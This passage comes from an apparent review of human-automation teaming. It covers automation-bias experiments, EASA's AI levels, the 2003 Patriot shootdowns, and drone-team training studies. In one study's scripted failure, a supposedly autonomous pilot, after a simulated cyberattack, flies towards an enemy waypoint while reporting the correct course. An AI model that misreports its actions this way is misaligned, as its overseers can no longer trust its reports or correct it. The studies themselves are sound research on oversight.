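| Remedy | Effect on commission errors | Effect on omission errors |
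|---|---|---|
| A second crew member | None detected | None detected |
| Telling people they must check | None detected | None detected |
| Showing "Verify" with each instruction | None detected | None detected |
| Explaining both kinds of error, and telling people they must check | Fell from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six | None detected |

The failure of the second crew member is surprising, because two people should have two chances to notice a mistake. Let *q* be the probability that one person fails to catch a wrong instruction, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the two people's failures. The probability that both fail is

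*q*² + *ρ*·*q*·(1 − *q*)

On average, participants followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, so *q* was about 0.54. If the two people's failures were independent (*ρ* = 0) and either person could stop the error, a pair would follow only 29% of them, or fewer than two. If they always failed together (*ρ* = 1), the pair would do no better than one person. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected an improvement as large as independence implies, but could have missed a small one.

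Skitka's results do not show why the pairs did no better. Both members may have relied on the aid at the same moments. Each may also have made less effort because the other was watching the gauges too, which psychologists call social loafing. Or the co-pilot may have noticed some errors too late, since a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds and the pilot could press a button before the co-pilot objected.

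The students also had no crew training, so the experiment tested the effect of adding a second person, not the effect of crew resource management (CRM). NASA ran a parallel study with professional pilots, and Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem in those crews. But every crew had two members, so the study could not show whether the second pilot reduced the bias.

### Speaking up when nobody has a doubt

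The crew of Flight 173 had the information they needed, but the captain was preoccupied with the landing gear while the two junior crew members worried about the fuel. Training junior crew to insist and captains to listen directly addresses that problem.

A false fire warning creates a different problem. Both pilots read the same message, have usually found such messages reliable, and want to act quickly. Psychological safety would help them voice a doubt, but neither has one because they both believe the warning.

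Skitka and her colleagues also suggest that people treat a computer as an authority, according to Aviation Today. CRM teaches people to challenge authority, but pilots may have different reasons for deferring to a display than to a captain. A first officer hesitates to correct a captain partly because the captain can take offence or damage the first officer's career. A display can't do either, and a pilot who obeys it may think that it is right or that checking is unnecessary, beliefs that assertiveness training doesn't change.

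CRM was designed to fix failures between people, so it would be unreasonable to dismiss it for not solving a different problem. Some of its routines also already extend to automation. For instance, pilots use "verbalize, verify, monitor" when they change an autopilot's mode. One calls out the change, the other confirms it, and both check that the aircraft does what they intended.

That routine works best for catching a pilot's wrong input. To catch a wrong output, at least one pilot has to look at something other than the display that shows it. An airline could require one pilot to read out a fire warning while the other checks the remaining engine indications before either touches the controls. Such clear roles would make the pilots less likely to fail together. This might work better than a general order to check because it specifies who checks what, but Skitka's experiment did not test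 it.

### Instruction about automation bias

Only the instruction about the errors themselves worked as a remedy in Skitka's experiment. It cut commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions. In the published version of the study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report fewer commission errors but no reduction in omission errors.

The difference makes sense because a wrong instruction appears on the screen at a particular moment, and a person who has learned to be wary can check it then. When the aid misses an event, nothing prompts the person to look. They would have to keep scanning the gauges, which is the work the aid was supposed to save, and is just as tiring for someone who knows about omission errors.

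Even the students who received the instruction followed 43% of the wrong prompts. Skitka's results do not include how often these students ignored correct prompts, so they may simply have become more sceptical of all prompts.

### Holding people accountable

Accountability can make people more careful in other kinds of judgement, so Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested it with automation. In one experiment, holding students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. In *Automation Bias* (1998), however, they found that imposing accountability on professional pilots did not significantly change their performance in a simulator.

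*Automation Bias* reports that the researchers later reanalyzed the data, comparing pilots by how accountable they felt for their performance and for how they used the automation. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which covers students and commercial pilots, reports that those who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify that it was working correctly and made fewer errors.

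This is weaker evidence than if holding pilots accountable had made them check more. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check the instruments, without one causing the other. Professional pilots may also already feel answerable for their passengers' lives, so that a researcher telling them they are accountable adds little. Either way, an airline cannot assume that a new rule about who is responsible will make pilots check more.

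The accountability people felt in these studies was for how they used the automation. An airline can ask pilots how they checked a warning without punishing them for honest mistakes, so this kind of accountability need not reduce psychological safety.

### Treating the automation as a member of the crew

Shively and colleagues propose extending CRM to the automation itself. They want communication to run in both directions, so that a pilot can question a recommendation and add missing information. If a passenger falls ill, for example, the pilot may have better information than the system about the hospitals near each airport. The system should show its reasons, its confidence and the alternatives it considered, and be able to evaluate a route the pilot suggests.

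"Working agreements" would settle roles by specifying in advance who does what and under which conditions. For example, a system might follow a route by itself until it detects a possible hazard, then need the pilot's approval before continuing. The team's human leader would need extensive training in what the system can and cannot do.

These ideas address the problem of shared trust better than ordinary CRM does. A pilot who sees that a fire warning rests on a single sensor has a specific reason to look for other evidence. But the paper is a proposal, with no experiment on whether crews would catch more machine errors, and parts of it could make matters worse. Shively and colleagues suggest that a system might need several ways to get the attention of a pilot who is not listening. A more insistent system would help when it is right but could cause more commission errors when it is wrong.

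The EU's SafeTeam project produced a framework for people who design or evaluate automated systems, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service. Users of the framework first analyse the tasks and interview the people involved, then apply principles for teamwork between people and automation, and then assess the design. Designing systems this way may prevent some of the confusion that crews would otherwise have to be trained to handle.

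### What European regulators ask of human-AI teams

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working out how its rules should treat AI in aircraft and air traffic control. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sets out four levels, based on the relationship between the system and the person using it:

| Level | What the AI system does |
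|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically, under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists two parts of level 2, cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). *EASA AI Concept Paper*, an independent essay on the agency's 2026 draft, explains that a cooperating system helps a person reach that person's goal, while a collaborating system and a person pursue a shared goal. If a flight has to divert, a cooperating system might work out the route to an airport the pilot has chosen, and a collaborating system might also help choose the airport. The essay adds that the person still carries most of the responsibility at level 2B.

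Roles are fairly clear when a pilot sets the goal and hands the system a defined task. If the pilot and the system work out a plan together, who decides what may shift during the flight, and the pilot has to know at each moment which decisions remain with the crew.

EASA first gave comprehensive guidance on level 2 in March 2024, in the second issue of its concept paper on AI. In November 2025 it responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. These cover level 1 (assistance) and level 2 (human-AI teaming), including human factors, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build the specifications into the rules for particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 it published a draft third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds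 level 3, where the person may be at a remote location or absent. Airlines do not yet have to follow the 2025 specifications or the 2026 draft, because both are still proposals.

EASA says the human role should be clear and workable, and should cover training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery from failures, because "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the role they expect a person to play is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. It also warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and wants organisations to keep monitoring systems after they enter service.

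Skitka's experiments are a good reason to press that question about realism, because her students often followed wrong instructions even when explicitly told to check. An applicant who writes that the pilot will verify the system's output would need simulator trials with false and missing warnings to show that pilots actually do so.

The same issue arises with AI tools that aviation organisations use on the ground. EASA suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Two employees who both rely on the tool's own display would not be verifying its outputs independently, even if they were willing to correct each other.

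## Patriot missile crews in the 2003 Iraq war

In the first two weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, US Army crews using Patriot, a largely automated air-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Like the students in Skitka's experiments, the crews acted on wrong information from a machine, but they believed that a missile was about to hit them or the troops they were protecting.

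Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies them as aircraft or as various kinds of missile. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The batteries were in Iraq and Kuwait to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

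### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both men aboard. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The Patriot crew saw a symbol on their radar screen for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They checked it with identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station sends a signal and a friendly aircraft automatically answers with a code, but they got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

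According to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so it could not have fired without a person's approval. But the operator had little to check the software's classification against. The software already treated a missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the missing reply was not independent evidence that the classification was right.

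The inquiry found contributory causes in the equipment, in the links between units, and in the crew's rules and training:

| Where the cause lay | What went wrong | What the inquiry concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado's equipment | The IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no cockpit warning | A reply would have prevented the launch |
| Patriot's software | The criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world | They should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat |
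| Links to other units | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, and the battery had no codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF | With a wider picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
| Flight planning | The return procedures took no account of where the Patriot batteries were | The Tornado might have taken a different route |
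| Rules for firing | The crew could fire in self-defence at whatever the system classified as an anti-radiation missile | The rules did not protect friendly aircraft well enough |
| Training | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed |

A working IFF would have saved the Tornado, however badly the Army had trained the Patriot crew. Even with the IFF broken, the aircraft would probably have survived if the crew had waited to fire.

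The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found similar problems across the war. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Air-defence units could not reliably share what they saw, so a battery could be "very much alone". The board also thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace with many friendly aircraft.

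### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for over 35 years, and the Army asked his laboratory to examine the human causes of the shootdowns.

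In his account, on 2 April electromagnetic interference with the radar caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, wanting them only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to a nearby Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

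The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and alerted the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery also reported a missile and concluded that the battery was its target. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

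Neither account gives the time available, but Hawley says that engagements with ballistic missiles are often too short for a crew to get outside permission. In both accounts, the staff mistakenly believed there was a missile, but the accounts differ on whether anyone decided to shoot at it.

If Hawley is right, the main failure was a lack of role clarity. The tactical director thought he still had a decision to make after the launchers were ready, but in the mode the system was in, that decision was no longer his. His team needed a shared mental model that included what the system would do next. The standby rule was meant to give people more control, but it also created an order that was easy to misunderstand.

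If Central Command is right, the second battery made matters worse by appearing to confirm the first. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) cites one possible explanation, which is that when Patriot radars close to each other follow the same aircraft, their pulses can produce a false missile track. The two radars would then share one error, just as two pilots do when they read the same false fire warning.

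### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot did its main job well. According to the Defense Science Board, it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But in the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 for every missile. If the software had misclassified one flight in 4,500 as a missile, about half of its missile warnings would have been false.

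The two aircraft that Patriot shot down were about one in 20,000 flights, but they made up two of its 11 engagements, or 18%. An operator who knew that the system hardly ever misclassified an aircraft could therefore still be wrong to assume that a missile warning was almost certainly true. To judge how much to trust a warning, crews had to know how common real missiles were as well as how well the software recognised them.

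Crews may have rejected other warnings, so the 18% isn't the share of all warnings that were false. Without that share, nobody can work out how well the crews caught the system's errors.

### How operators became monitors

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the US built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no airliners or friendly jets. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using this mode. Hawley explains that this changed in the 1991 Gulf War because people could not work through the steps of engaging a ballistic missile fast enough. The operators' job then changed from deciding when to fire to noticing when the system should not fire.

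The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate, which usually includes taking over when the automation fails. Automation also takes away the everyday work from which people would learn how to take over.

Losing practice matters for Patriot operators because unusual tracks require expert judgement. Someone who controls every engagement gradually learns which tracks look odd, while someone who monitors the system mostly watches it get things right. Bainbridge pointed out that the first people to monitor an automated system can draw on skills from doing the work by hand, but the next generation can't. The Army made this problem worse after 1991 by using less experienced crews and giving them less training.

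Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot effectively watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, the commander at the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

An operator with a minute to decide needs a reason to overrule the machine. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no direct link to headquarters, and so no good second source of information. They also had too little time to retrace how the software had reached its classification. Bainbridge saw this as a basic difficulty with computers that decide faster than people or use more information. A person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result is plausible. The software's classification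 was plausible, because an anti-radiation missile could be expected to fly at a radar in a war zone.

The operator's formal role was quite clear, since semi-automatic mode gave him the power to refuse to fire. He already had the authority that some AI laws now require organisations to give human overseers, but he lacked the means to use it well.

### Drills and trust in the system

The British inquiry described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as "fully trained", while Hawley thinks Patriot training was inadequate. Both can be true, because the crew could meet the Army's standard and still be unprepared for a false alarm. An Army board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Crews qualified for operations by carrying out set procedures correctly, and Hawley argues that this left them, like the software, able to handle familiar situations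 but not ambiguous ones.

He recommends practising on hard cases so that crews learn when to trust the system and when to check it more closely. Scharre reports that the Army had instead encouraged what its own investigation called "trusting the system without question".

The Army had reason to want crews to fire quickly, because a battery that waits too long may be destroyed and the troops it protects may die. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile because of a timing error in its software, and the Scud killed 28 US soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Teaching crews to doubt every warning could cause more disasters like that one.

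Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference in 2003, because they would still have had very little time and information. This is persuasive for the Tornado, though a crew that had practised with false alarms might have waited for more of the minute it had. It is less persuasive for Hawley's version of the F/A-18 shootdown, in which the tactical director only needed to remember that a launcher in automatic mode would fire once it was ready. Training can teach that, and he could have acted on it without working out that the track was false.

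### Known faults that did not reach the crews

Many of these dangers were already known. Testers had found that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but according to Ding, neither the designers nor the trainers acted on this. He blames the way the US military buys software. The Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, settled the requirements first and tested the system with its users only near the end, when major changes were slow and expensive, which left operators to cope with the remaining faults.

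Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in 1992, when he summarised the research on people and automation in a paper for the air-defence community. He urged the developers of the system and its training to be cautious, but "got nowhere". After the shootdowns, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. Hawley has an interest in telling this story, but the exercises and tests that revealed the same faults support his account.

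The case therefore provides fairly strong evidence that continuous learning matters, including learning by the people who design and buy a system. It provides much less evidence about psychological safety. The crews seem to have trusted the system, and the published accounts do not describe a crew member who doubted it and was afraid to say so. Hawley did speak up, but nobody with the power to change Patriot acted on what he said.

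### Who took the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame an operator who had little real control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that an operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology's reputation.

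The Tornado case does not fit this pattern. Investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry found causes in the software, the aircraft, the rules and the planning.

The F/A-18 case fits the idea of a moral crumple zone better. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not ending the engagement after the launch, when the board thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and says the crews in both incidents did what they had been trained to do. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* also reported that investigators found violations of launch procedures, but the public summary gave no details. Central Command decided that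 no disciplinary action was warranted, so the tactical director came close to being a moral crumple zone but the official outcome did not make him one.

A 2017 naval accident is a clearer example. The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. US transport investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. Ding writes that the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but did not hold the people responsible for the software accountable.

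Sparing an operator from blame does not ensure that anyone else fixes the problem. When an inquiry finds eight contributory factors in several organisations, each organisation can regard the accident as mostly someone else's fault. Role clarity therefore has to include who must correct a known problem, as well as who may fire.

### What changed after 2003

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This made clear who would decide, but a ballistic missile could hit before a crew received permission. No more ballistic missiles came, and Patriot did not fire again in that war. The lack of further accidents is therefore weak evidence for the new rule, because crews never had to follow it under attack.

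The Army later added more oversight to the steps before a launch. It also included incidents like those of 2003 in its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. For Hawley, the most important change was that the Army accepted Patriot could be wrong. But he says training did not become much longer, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

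Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems in the system and the training. A year later, Hawley reported that similar incidents still happened in tests of new Patriot software, especially when the tests went off script and crews faced something unfamiliar. Hawley's account deserves more weight because it describes how crews behaved in tests, while Scharre's is a single sentence in a footnote. But Hawley gives no figures, so the incidents may still have become rarer.

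The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. If Bainbridge is right, more control will help only when operators also have enough practice and information to use it. Hawley does not want people to approve every launch, because a large missile attack would overwhelm them.

A fair test would have to include both real threats and friendly aircraft, so that it could measure how often crews stop a mistaken launch and how often they wrongly stop a necessary one. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, noted in 2005 that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

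## Drone-control teams trained to work with an autonomous pilot

Hawley's argument for training Patriot crews on hard cases rests mostly on what went wrong for crews who had not practised them. A stronger test would give teams different training and then put them all through the same failures. Nancy Cooke, a cognitive scientist at Arizona State University, and her colleagues have run such tests with a simulated drone.

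### A task that takes three people

In the simulation, a team of three flies a drone from one waypoint to the next and photographs targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route and knows each waypoint's speed and altitude limits. The pilot controls the drone's heading, speed and altitude. The photographer sets the camera and knows how high and how fast the drone should fly for a good picture.

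For each target, the navigator first tells the pilot where to go and which limits apply. The pilot and the photographer then agree on a speed and altitude that suit the camera and stay within those limits. Finally, the photographer tells the other two whether the picture is good, so they know whether to move on or try again.

The team members communicate by typing. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes an experiment with all-human teams in which a typed message waited 10.5 seconds on average before the recipient opened it. Asking a question and getting an answer would therefore take about 21 seconds, plus the time to think and type. A team saves that time if its members send information before anyone asks for it, which researchers call pushing, as opposed to pulling, or asking for it. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021),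 a review of the field, describes pushing as a characteristic of effective teams.

### Software in the pilot's seat

Cooke and colleagues compared teams with three kinds of pilot. Ten teams had an inexperienced human pilot, ten had an experimenter who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments, and ten had an autonomous agent that the US Air Force Research Laboratory built on a computer model of human thinking.

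The agent could fly the drone and exchange messages, but it could fail to understand unfamiliar wording or misspellings. The researchers gave its teammates sample messages to imitate and warned them that it would probably not recognise "haere" as the waypoint "H-area". In four missions, it stopped interacting with its teammates.

| Pilot | Mission score | Efficiency at each target | Status updates |
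|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 293 | 820 | 14.9 |
| Inexperienced person | 249 | 866 | 19.3 |
| Experimenter with a script | 398 | 939 | 25.5 |

Both scores start at 1,000. At each target, a team loses one efficiency point for every second the drone spends within the target's radius, and 200 points for a missed photo. Teams with the agent had about the same mission scores as teams with a novice pilot (the difference could be chance), but were less efficient at each target.

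Teams with the experimenter did best on every measure, although their navigators and photographers were as new to the task as those on other teams. Part of the advantage was better flying, but Cooke and colleagues think the experimenter's well-timed messages also taught their teammates to communicate better.

The teams with the agent made few inquiries about each other's status from the start, and this changed little with practice. They made 5.5 in the first mission and 5.8 in the last, while the novice teams went from 14.2 to 7.4. The researchers describe the teams with the agent as pulling information more than pushing it, but these counts suggest something slightly different.

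Believing that the pilot is a machine may also affect how people behave. In another experiment, all 20 teams had a human pilot, but the researchers told half of the teams that the pilot was synthetic. These teams performed no differently from the others, but their navigators and photographers rated the pilot as a better team member, and the teams reported less workload by the last mission.

Teams with a supposedly synthetic pilot also made more suggestions (696 against 511), although the overall difference was not statistically significant. Cooke and colleagues interpret the extra suggestions as a need to control the machine. Greater psychological safety might also explain them, since Lyons and colleagues propose that machine teammates could increase it by not judging people, but Cooke and colleagues did not measure psychological safety. When asked afterwards, 90% of the navigators and photographers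 in these teams said they had suspected that the pilot was human, although the question may have prompted that answer.

### Training people for an unreliable pilot

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tested whether training could prepare people for a pilot that sometimes fails. They divided 60 people into 30 pairs, each made up of a navigator and a photographer, and gave each pair a supposedly autonomous pilot. A researcher secretly played the pilot from another room, following a script so that it would fail in the same ways for every team.

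Each team had a 30-minute slide lesson and a 40-minute practice mission. Everyone learned their controls, their roles and the normal sequence of messages, and heard that the pilot was a computer program with limited language. The researchers then varied the training, with ten teams in each group:

- **Control training** covered only these basics.
- **Coordination training** added slides about what information each teammate had, and encouraged people to share it. In the practice mission, the agent waited only 20 seconds before sending or requesting important information, instead of 60. The researchers hoped that its teammates would pick up the habit.
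- **Calibration training** added a warning that the agent was still in development, made mistakes and required persistence. In the practice mission the agent was slow to reply, and a researcher prompted people to send their message again because it might be malfunctioning.

Calibration training was meant to lower people's expectations of the agent without making them give up on it.

The teams then flew five 40-minute missions. The first had no failures, and the other four had two each. Johnson and colleagues distinguish automation failures, which affect the equipment, from autonomy failures, which affect the agent. They left one mixed failure out of the analysis.

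| What failed | What happened | What the team had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The photographer's flight data disappeared | Send the data from another workstation |
| Equipment | The pilot's flight data disappeared | Send the data from another workstation |
| Equipment | The photographer could no longer send messages to the pilot | Pass messages through the navigator |
| Equipment | All the team's screens shut down and restarted one after another | Realise that everyone had the problem and agree on the settings early |
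| Agent | It did not understand messages and kept asking for the same information | Keep sending accurate information until it understood |
| Agent | It flew at the wrong speed and altitude | Keep sending accurate information until it understood |
| Agent | After a simulated cyberattack, it flew towards an enemy waypoint while reporting the correct course | Alert an outside intelligence contact and return to the route |

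To overcome a failure, a team usually also had to take a good photo of the target within a time limit, which ranged from five and a half to ten minutes.

### What each kind of training changed

Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with agent failures. Neither prediction was right.

| Outcome | Coordination training compared with control | Calibration training compared with control |
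|---|---|---|
| Pushing relative to pulling | Higher (p = .030) | No clear difference (p = .517) |
| Efficiency at each target | Higher (p = .007) | No clear difference (p = .173) |
| Equipment failures overcome | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Agent failures overcome | More (p = .024) | No clear difference |
| "I trusted the pilot", after the last mission | No clear difference (p = .164) | Higher (p = .002) |
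| Eight questions about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Coordination training seems to have made teams better at routinely exchanging information. That helped when the agent misunderstood something, because teams could often fix this by sending it accurate information again. Equipment failures required more improvisation, such as sending a message through someone who did not normally pass it on, and the training had not covered that.

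This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after their prediction had failed. Each group faced only 30 agent failures, three for each of its ten teams. The efficiency result is probably less certain than its p-value suggests, because the analysis treated individual targets as the data points, although they came from 30 teams and results from the same team tend to be alike.

It is also unclear which part of the coordination training worked. Johnson and colleagues credit the agent's example, but the same teams had seen slides with instructions to share information. An experiment that gave some teams only the slides and others only the prompt agent could separate the two effects.

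The communication measure divides the number of pushes by the number of pulls, so a team can raise its score by asking fewer questions, even when it needs the answers. A study of low-, medium- and high-performing teams on the same simulator found that requests for information were particularly important to success when failures occurred. But in Johnson's experiment, the teams with coordination training also worked more efficiently and overcame more agent failures, so their higher ratio probably reflected better communication.

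### Whether better-calibrated trust improves teamwork

Teams that received calibration training trusted the autonomous pilot about as much after the last mission as after the first. Trust ended lower in the other groups. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the warning in the training prepared people for failures, so the failures damaged their trust less.

However, steady trust may not match how reliable the agent is. Between the two questionnaires, the agent had misunderstood messages, flown at the wrong speed and headed for an enemy waypoint while reporting that it was on course, so trusting it less could be reasonable. The groups' trust also differed significantly only after the last mission, so there is little sign that the warning lowered trust at the start, as the researchers had intended it to.

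The researchers could have measured calibration by asking, for example, whether people doubted the position the agent reported during the cyberattack but believed its ordinary position reports.

Even perfectly calibrated trust might not have helped much in this task. Johnson and colleagues point out that only the agent could fly the drone, so its teammates had to work with it or give up.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the agent succeeds at 95% of targets in normal conditions but only 30% during failures, and that failures affect a fifth of the targets. A team that always relies on it succeeds at

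0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 82% of targets.

Now suppose the team can also fly the drone by hand, and succeeds 60% of the time when it does. If its members know when to distrust the agent, they can take over during failures and succeed at

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 88% of targets.

Without manual control, the team's success rate stays at 82%, no matter how accurately its members judge the agent. The team can still improve by helping the agent recover. If resending information raises the agent's success rate during failures from 30% to 50%, the team's rate rises to 86%. These numbers are invented, but they show how coordination training could help in a task where calibrated trust makes little difference.

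Calibrated trust should matter more for a nurse who can ignore a risk score and use her own judgement, provided that she can recognise when not to follow the score and has a better option.

Johnson's experiment also suggests that raising trust may not improve a team's performance. Calibration training led to higher trust at the end, but performance did not clearly improve. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*, found that low-performing teams in the drone simulator trusted the agent less than other teams did, but a team may also lose trust because it is doing badly.

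Johnson and colleagues found no clear improvement from the calibration training, but with only ten teams in each group, they could easily have missed a modest benefit. The p-values imply that the calibration group's efficiency was roughly midway between that of the other two groups, and the experiment could not reliably distinguish it from either.

It also makes sense to teach people to keep sharing information with an AI teammate when systems fail. Bhatti, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, found that during failures people trusted their human teammates more and volunteered more information to them. Between people and the supposed AI, trust and volunteered information both decreased. People may therefore tell an AI teammate less when it needs more information to recover.

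### Procedural training, cross-training and perturbation training

Johnson's experiment tested only two ways of preparing a team. The training chapter of the National Academies report describes three established methods from research on human teams.

In procedural training, a team repeats a standard way of working, and the trainer reinforces correct performance. A drone team might practise the same sequence of messages at every target until it becomes automatic. This suits work where departing from the procedure is dangerous, but it is risky when a situation does not fit the procedure, as the Patriot crews' rote drills show.

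In cross-training, people learn their teammates' jobs. The navigator might spend a practice mission in the photographer's seat and find out how a late change of altitude spoils a picture. In perturbation training, a trainer disrupts the team's work so that its members have to find another way to coordinate. The trainer might cut the link between the photographer and the pilot without warning, so that the team has to discover that the navigator can pass messages between them.

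*Training adaptive teams* (Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen, 2010) compared these methods in 26 all-human drone teams. Each team flew nine missions, three of which tested how well it adapted to something new. Teams with perturbation training significantly outperformed the others in two of those three. Cross-trained teams had the highest average in the other and gained more shared knowledge of teamwork. Procedural training produced the least adaptive teams.

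According to ASU News' *Article on training adaptive teams earns professors, postdoc national recognition*, the result somewhat surprised Cooke because many people assume that cross-training is the best way to make a team adaptable. It also suggests that role clarity, though useful, is not enough when a failure disrupts the usual roles, because the team also needs practice at rearranging them. Each method was tested with only eight or nine teams, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study.

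An earlier report on this research, *Knowledge training versus process training* (Gorman, Cooke and colleagues, 2007), suggests that the kind of practice still mattered after a long break. When teams returned at least eight weeks later, those that had learned a rigid procedure did significantly worse in one of the later missions, while perturbation training led to better performance under a high workload.

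Perturbation training might help with the equipment failures that coordination training did not, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that future research combine the two. But perturbation training that works for human teams may not work for human-AI teams. When a link fails, a human pilot can work out that a message from the navigator really came from the photographer. An agent that expects each kind of information from a particular person might reject or misunderstand it.

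Cross-training has a similar limitation. A navigator can learn a lot from trying the pilot's job, but an agent built only to fly learns nothing about the navigator's job in return, so its human teammates would have to compensate.

### Training for AI systems that keep changing

In 2022, the National Academies committee listed ten gaps in research on training human-AI teams, including how training affects trust between the people and the AI. Johnson's experiment, published months earlier, had begun to address this gap, but it used a single simulated task, and its two measures of trust gave different results.

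The committee also recommended training people with both accurate and inaccurate AI, so they could cope when a system failed. It asked when teams should practise varied situations and when they should learn a standard procedure. The drone experiments suggest that the answer depends on the kind of failure. A well-practised exchange of messages may be enough when an agent needs the same information again, but not when the usual channel is unavailable.

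The committee was also concerned that an AI system can change after people have learned to work with it, so organisations have to keep reassessing their training. Johnson's participants trained once, for 70 minutes, and then worked with an agent that did not learn. In a workplace, a software update may make a warning about a particular weakness out of date, and staff may keep checking for the old fault while missing a new one.

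Some of these questions were still open in September 2025, when Asiala and McCarthy discussed what to teach and how to give people realistic expectations of AI teammates (*Team Training in the Age of AI*, 2025). They also asked whether an AI agent used in training should start out more helpful or less helpful. A more helpful agent could build trust quickly, but people might come to rely on it too much.

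Language models change what such training has to cover. They can interpret ordinary messages, including misspelt ones, so people no longer need templates like those in Cooke's experiment. But a misinterpretation can be harder to notice, because the model may reply fluently and then act on it. Johnson's agent, by contrast, often repeated its request for information when it failed to interpret a message, which alerted its teammates to the problem.

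People working with such an agent would have to compare its messages with its actions, as Johnson's teams had to during the cyberattack. An experiment could give some teams practice with this kind of failure and others only a general warning. If people could also take over the controls, the experiment could test whether they do so when the agent is wrong and not when it is right.

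## Intensive-care teams with a self-adjusting ventilator

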